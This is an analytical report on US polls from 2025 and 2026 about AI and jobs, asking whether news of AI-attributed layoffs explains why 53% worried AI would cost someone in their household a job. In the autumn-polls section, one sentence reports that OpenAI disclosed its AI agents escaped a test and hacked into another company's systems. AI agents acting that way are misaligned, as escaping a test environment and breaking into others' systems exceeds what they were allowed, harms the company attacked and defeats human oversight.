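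Annenberg asked directly about jobs in both rounds, but with different questions. It asked about respondents' own jobs only in the spring. In the summer, it asked what effect AI would have on employment, and 58% expected a negative one. The first round also came too late to measure opinion before the wave of layoffs, since Amazon had already announced both of its large cuts. Block announced its own nine days after the interviews began.

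### Worry about AI in general

Pew's results also suggest that people became more pessimistic about jobs without becoming more worried about AI as a whole. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Between August 2024 and June 2026, this general concern rose by one percentage point, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven.

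Overall concern was stable in the year to June 2026, but it rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Quinnipiac, by contrast, found that Americans had become more negative about AI in several areas. Between its two polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the same about education rose from 54% to 64%. Those rises are nearly as large as the one for job opportunities, so the growing pessimism about jobs may have been part of a broader growth in pessimism about AI.

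Question wording probably explains some of the disagreement. Quinnipiac's question about daily life lacks the middle answer that Pew offers, so a slight change of feeling can move someone from one side to the other. The share of people undecided on that question also fell, from 18% to 11% in 2026. But the lack of a middle answer can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup offers one and still found an 8-point rise in the share who thought AI did more harm than good.

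### Polls in the autumn

Polls from later in 2026 show continued unease about AI but provide little information about jobs. In a four-day poll that ended on September 20, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). That was up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. The poll had only 1,277 respondents, so the 3-point rise since August could easily be chance.

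By then, OpenAI had also disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems, and 69% of respondents had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People who had become more negative about AI since the spring could have been thinking of hacking rather than layoffs.

In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can hold that view because of jobs, safety, electricity bills or all three.

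Gallup's August survey is the latest of the repeated polls on jobs, so these polls can't show whether workers became more worried after AI-attributed cuts rose again in November.

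## Whether news of the cuts explains the 53%

Reuters wrote only that its June poll "followed" a wave of AI-related job cuts. No known study has measured how much this wave contributed to Americans' worry.

There is a good case that news of the cuts contributed a lot to the 53%. For eight months, people read that Amazon, Block, Meta and other companies they knew were laying off thousands of employees while talking about AI. Years of earlier automation forecasts had rarely named an employer. A claims adjuster who reads that a profitable company has let almost half its staff go, and that its chief executive expects others to follow, has a concrete reason to wonder whether insurers will do the same. This argument hardly depends on whether AI caused the layoffs. Readers who saw Intuit's cuts described as AI-related could be frightened even though Intuit denied the link.

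News of the cuts may not explain the 53%, because most Americans already expected AI to cost jobs before Amazon's first announcement. Workers' fears had also risen just as much between 2021 and 2023, when hardly any employer blamed AI for layoffs. People may have become worried through using AI, hearing executives' forecasts, struggling to find work or distrusting the technology. Stories about layoffs would then have given them an example of what they already believed.

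Both arguments can be partly right. If household worry stood between 39% and 50% in 2025, as the repeated polls roughly suggest, it rose by 3 to 14 points before June 2026. Even if the cuts caused the whole rise, they would account for at most about a quarter of the 53%. The rest of the worry predates this wave of cuts, though earlier layoffs may have contributed to it.

### Who was worried in June

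Reuters reported that worry was about the same across age groups, genders and education levels, but gave no figures for those groups. Ipsos did publish results by party.

| Share of adults who | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are concerned that AI will put someone in the household out of work | 61% | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Are concerned that AI will eliminate jobs in some professions | 84% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
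| Are concerned about the increased use of AI | 80% | 71% | 70% | 73% |
| Regularly use AI | 38% | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Disapprove of President Trump's handling of the economy | 93% | 30% | 68% | 64% |

The layoffs fell most heavily on technology staff, who are a small group. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) found that technology workers made up 13% of laid-off workers in early 2026 but only 6% of people with jobs. Even if every technology worker lived with one other adult, these households would contain less than 12% of adults. Most of the 53% therefore had no direct connection to the industry with the most cuts.

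If people's worry depended only on the risk to their own jobs, programmers and other office workers should have been much more worried than retirees or roofers. An even spread of worry suggests a cause that reaches nearly everyone, as national news does. A Federal Reserve survey of about 1,300 heads of household also suggests a widely shared cause. According to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later, with increases in nearly all industries, age groups and education levels. The second round of interviews came about six weeks after Amazon's first announcement.

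But ChatGPT and forecasts of mass unemployment also reach nearly everyone. The household question probably also made men's and women's answers more alike, because a husband and wife may both worry about the same job.

In June and July, 89% of adults under 30 told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69% of those 65 and older. If such news were the main cause of household worry, young adults should have been clearly more worried than older ones. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because Annenberg asked about AI in general, and older people may have heard plenty about layoffs and little else about AI.

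#### Why Democrats were more worried

The 14-point difference between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be due to chance. Reuters noted that the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates, but graduates were not noticeably more worried than other people. AI use can't explain the difference either, because the parties hardly differed on it.

News coverage could explain some of the 14-point difference in worry between Democrats and Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Even if everyone who had heard that much was worried and nobody else was, this difference in exposure would account for only 9 of the 14 points. Democrats and Republicans may also have read different stories.

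The gap between the parties also predates the spring layoffs. In February and March, before Meta and Intuit announced their cuts, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Annenberg they were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, also a 14-point difference. A more likely explanation is that Democrats were more pessimistic about the economy under a Republican president, and people who expect a bad economy can more easily imagine losing their jobs.

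Party differences explain little of the 53%. If Democrats had been only as worried as Republicans, the national figure would have been about 49%.

### Experiments with warnings about AI and jobs

Researchers can measure the effect of a warning by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Two experiments come close to the question here, but both took place before the wave of cuts. Participants read forecasts or political statements, and none read about layoffs at a named company.

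*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment that divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three groups that each read a short text. In each text, experts expected AI to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, but the date differed (2026, 2030 or 2060). Taken together, the texts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, calls the increase modest.

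Nearer dates did not make people more worried. Only the 2060 text produced a statistically significant rise in worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable. This is some evidence against the idea that people became afraid because the threat felt close. But news that a company has already dismissed 4,000 people may be more convincing than any forecast.

The other, larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a made-up politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. When they then wrote arguments for or against government action, they were 12.1 percentage points more likely to mention job losses than people who had read no statement.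 A balanced statement raised mentions by 5.5 points, and an optimistic one lowered them by 2.9.

Reading a few paragraphs can evidently bring job losses to mind. But people may mention job losses without fearing for their own household, and some participants may have repeated what they had just read. Even in the group that read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce employment.

These results allow a rough guess at how much layoff news could have raised worry. If six in ten adults saw the stories, their household worry rose by the same 12.1 points, and the effect lasted until June, the national figure would have risen by about 7 points (0.6 × 12.1). That leaves 46 of the 53 points to explain. The true effect could be larger because people saw many stories over several months, or smaller because they forgot most of them.

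At least some people connect their worry to such news. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 28 students and interviews with some of them about their reasons. One who had wanted to be a developer cited "news that big tech companies are letting go of developers and using AI instead". The study is far too small to show how common that reason is, and computer science students have more cause than most people to notice layoffs at technology companies.

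### How many people noticed the layoffs

People surveyed by Annenberg did not report hearing more about AI after the spring layoffs. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount was 78% in February and March and 76% in June and July, although AI-attributed cuts reached their record in between. The share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. Layoff stories could still have replaced other AI stories without changing these totals.

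Ipsos came closer to measuring personal contact with layoffs in a poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. From June 11 to 16, just after the Reuters poll, it interviewed 1,533 people who were working or wanted work. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) lists a question on whether respondents personally knew anyone who had lost a job in the previous three months, but Ipsos withheld the answers. Those answers would be only partial evidence here, because they would cover layoffs for any reason.

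In the answers that Ipsos did release, only 6% of employed respondents thought AI would replace their job. If two earners in a home answered independently, the chance that at least one of them thought so would be about 12%. Most of the 53% were therefore probably worried about something they considered possible but did not expect.

In the same survey, 67% said AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, when the only other choice was that it would make work better. People who expect harm to workers in general but not to themselves probably formed that view more from news or conversation than from their own workplace.

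But this difference is older than the layoffs. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analyzed a Pew survey from December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. 71% of workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, while 40% expected a major impact on themselves. The question did not specify whether the impact would be good or bad.

In August, Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reported that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 said they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. By contrast, James and Pendell found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff.

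Both figures could be accurate, because many people can know the same laid-off worker. From January 2025 through July 2026, employers attributed about 168,000 cuts to AI, or roughly one for every 1,000 people in the labor force. If all those cuts had happened and were spread randomly, someone who knew 320 workers would have had a 27% chance of knowing at least one person affected (1 − 0.999³²⁰). The actual chance was probably lower, because some of the cuts had yet to happen and technology workers tend to know each other. But respondents could also have blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes. The poll still suggests that worry can spread by word of mouth as well as through headlines.

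### Other reasons to worry

#### Forecasts

Menon and Zhang's experiment is better evidence about forecasts than about layoffs, because its participants read forecasts. Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI* notes that workers heard many of them, including warnings of a "white-collar bloodbath". Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs predicted AI could displace 6% to 7% of the US workforce if companies adopted it widely. That would be more than 10 million people, over a hundred times the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI from January to May.

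Forecasts and layoffs often appeared in the same story, so their effects are hard to separate. In his letter about Block's layoffs, Dorsey also predicted that other companies would follow. Without the layoffs, fewer people would have heard or believed that prediction.

#### Using AI at work

Makridis found that frequent users of AI were more afraid of losing their jobs, and a second study supports this. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users with similar jobs and backgrounds, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate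 3.2 percentage points higher.

The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming and designing technology, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. The researchers think people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job. They found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI, so they doubt workers were reacting to job losses around them.

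That explanation is plausible but accounts for little of the total. Even if using AI caused the whole difference between users and non-users, removing that effect would lower the average only from 20% to 18%. Hartley and colleagues also did not measure how much layoff news people saw, and programmers who use AI all day probably read more about cuts at Block and Meta than other workers do.

Annenberg's spring survey shows no clear link between using AI and worrying about losing work. Among employed respondents, about 42% of heavy users, 38% of light users and 46% of non-users were worried about losing their job or hours. The margin of error for non-users is about 12 points, so a link is still possible.

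In the Reuters poll, 50% of graduates used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. If using AI were an important cause of worry, graduates should have been more worried, but the difference might be too small to notice. Even if the share of people who were worried were 10 points higher among regular users than among everyone else, it would be only 1.6 points higher among graduates than among non-graduates.

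#### A weak job market

People also fear losing a job more when they expect trouble finding another. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. James and Pendell found that the share of employees whose employer was cutting staff nearly tripled between spring 2022 and summer 2025, then held steady at about 21%. Most of that increase came before the wave of AI-attributed cuts.

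The household question names AI, so someone worried only about slow hiring should have answered that they were not concerned. But workers often can't tell whether AI is to blame for changes in their jobs, as Fortune (2026) noted in an article on a worker survey. A graduate who has sent out 200 applications without a reply could blame AI, high interest rates or both.

#### Distrust of AI

Many Americans distrusted AI before the months with the most cuts. In a mid-February poll, YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted it little or not at all. Pew Research Center found that general concern about AI has grown since 2021 and that, among people aged 30 and older, most of the increase came in the first two years.

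People who distrust AI may express concern on any question about it. Democrats were more worried than Republicans on all three AI questions that Ipsos released, which fits a general attitude better than a response to layoffs. But layoffs can also cause distrust. They gave Americans some reason to doubt that businesses would use AI responsibly, and the share who trusted businesses to do so fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup.

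### What happened when AI-attributed cuts fell

AI-attributed cuts fell by more than 95% between May and October. If people were worried mainly by the latest headlines, their worry should have eased by autumn. The polls show no sign of that. Workers' fears for their own jobs were higher in August than a year earlier, and the share of people who said AI harms society reached a new high in September.

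This is a poor test, because no pollster is known to have repeated the household question. The August result can't show whether workers' fears had fallen since May, and the September question was not about jobs. The monthly count also depends on how employers explain their layoffs, and a headline can link a cut to AI even when the company denies it. People may also stay afraid long after the news stories stop.

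### How a survey could settle it

A pollster could learn much more by asking the same people the household question several times, along with which companies on a list had recently cut jobs because of AI. The list should include a few companies that had made no such cuts, to detect guessing. The pollster would also need to ask whether respondents knew someone who had lost a job, how easy it was to find work, and how much they used and trusted AI. If worry rose mainly among people who had learned of the layoffs between surveys, and the other answers could not explain the rise, that would be good evidence that the news mattered.

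An experiment could separate the effect of layoff news from that of executives' forecasts. One group would read a news story about a company that cut jobs and cited AI, and another would read the same story with a reorganization given as the reason. A third would read an executive's forecast without any layoffs, and a fourth an unrelated business story. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability would take about 1,570 people in each, or some 6,300 in all, which is about 40% more than Ipsos interviewed in June. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

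By December 2026, though, most participants would already have seen similar stories, so the experiment would measure the effect of reading one more. Annenberg may already have better-timed data, because Block's announcement came during its spring interviews. Researchers could compare people who answered the question about their own jobs before the announcement with those who answered after it. They would have to allow for differences between people who respond promptly and people who need reminding.
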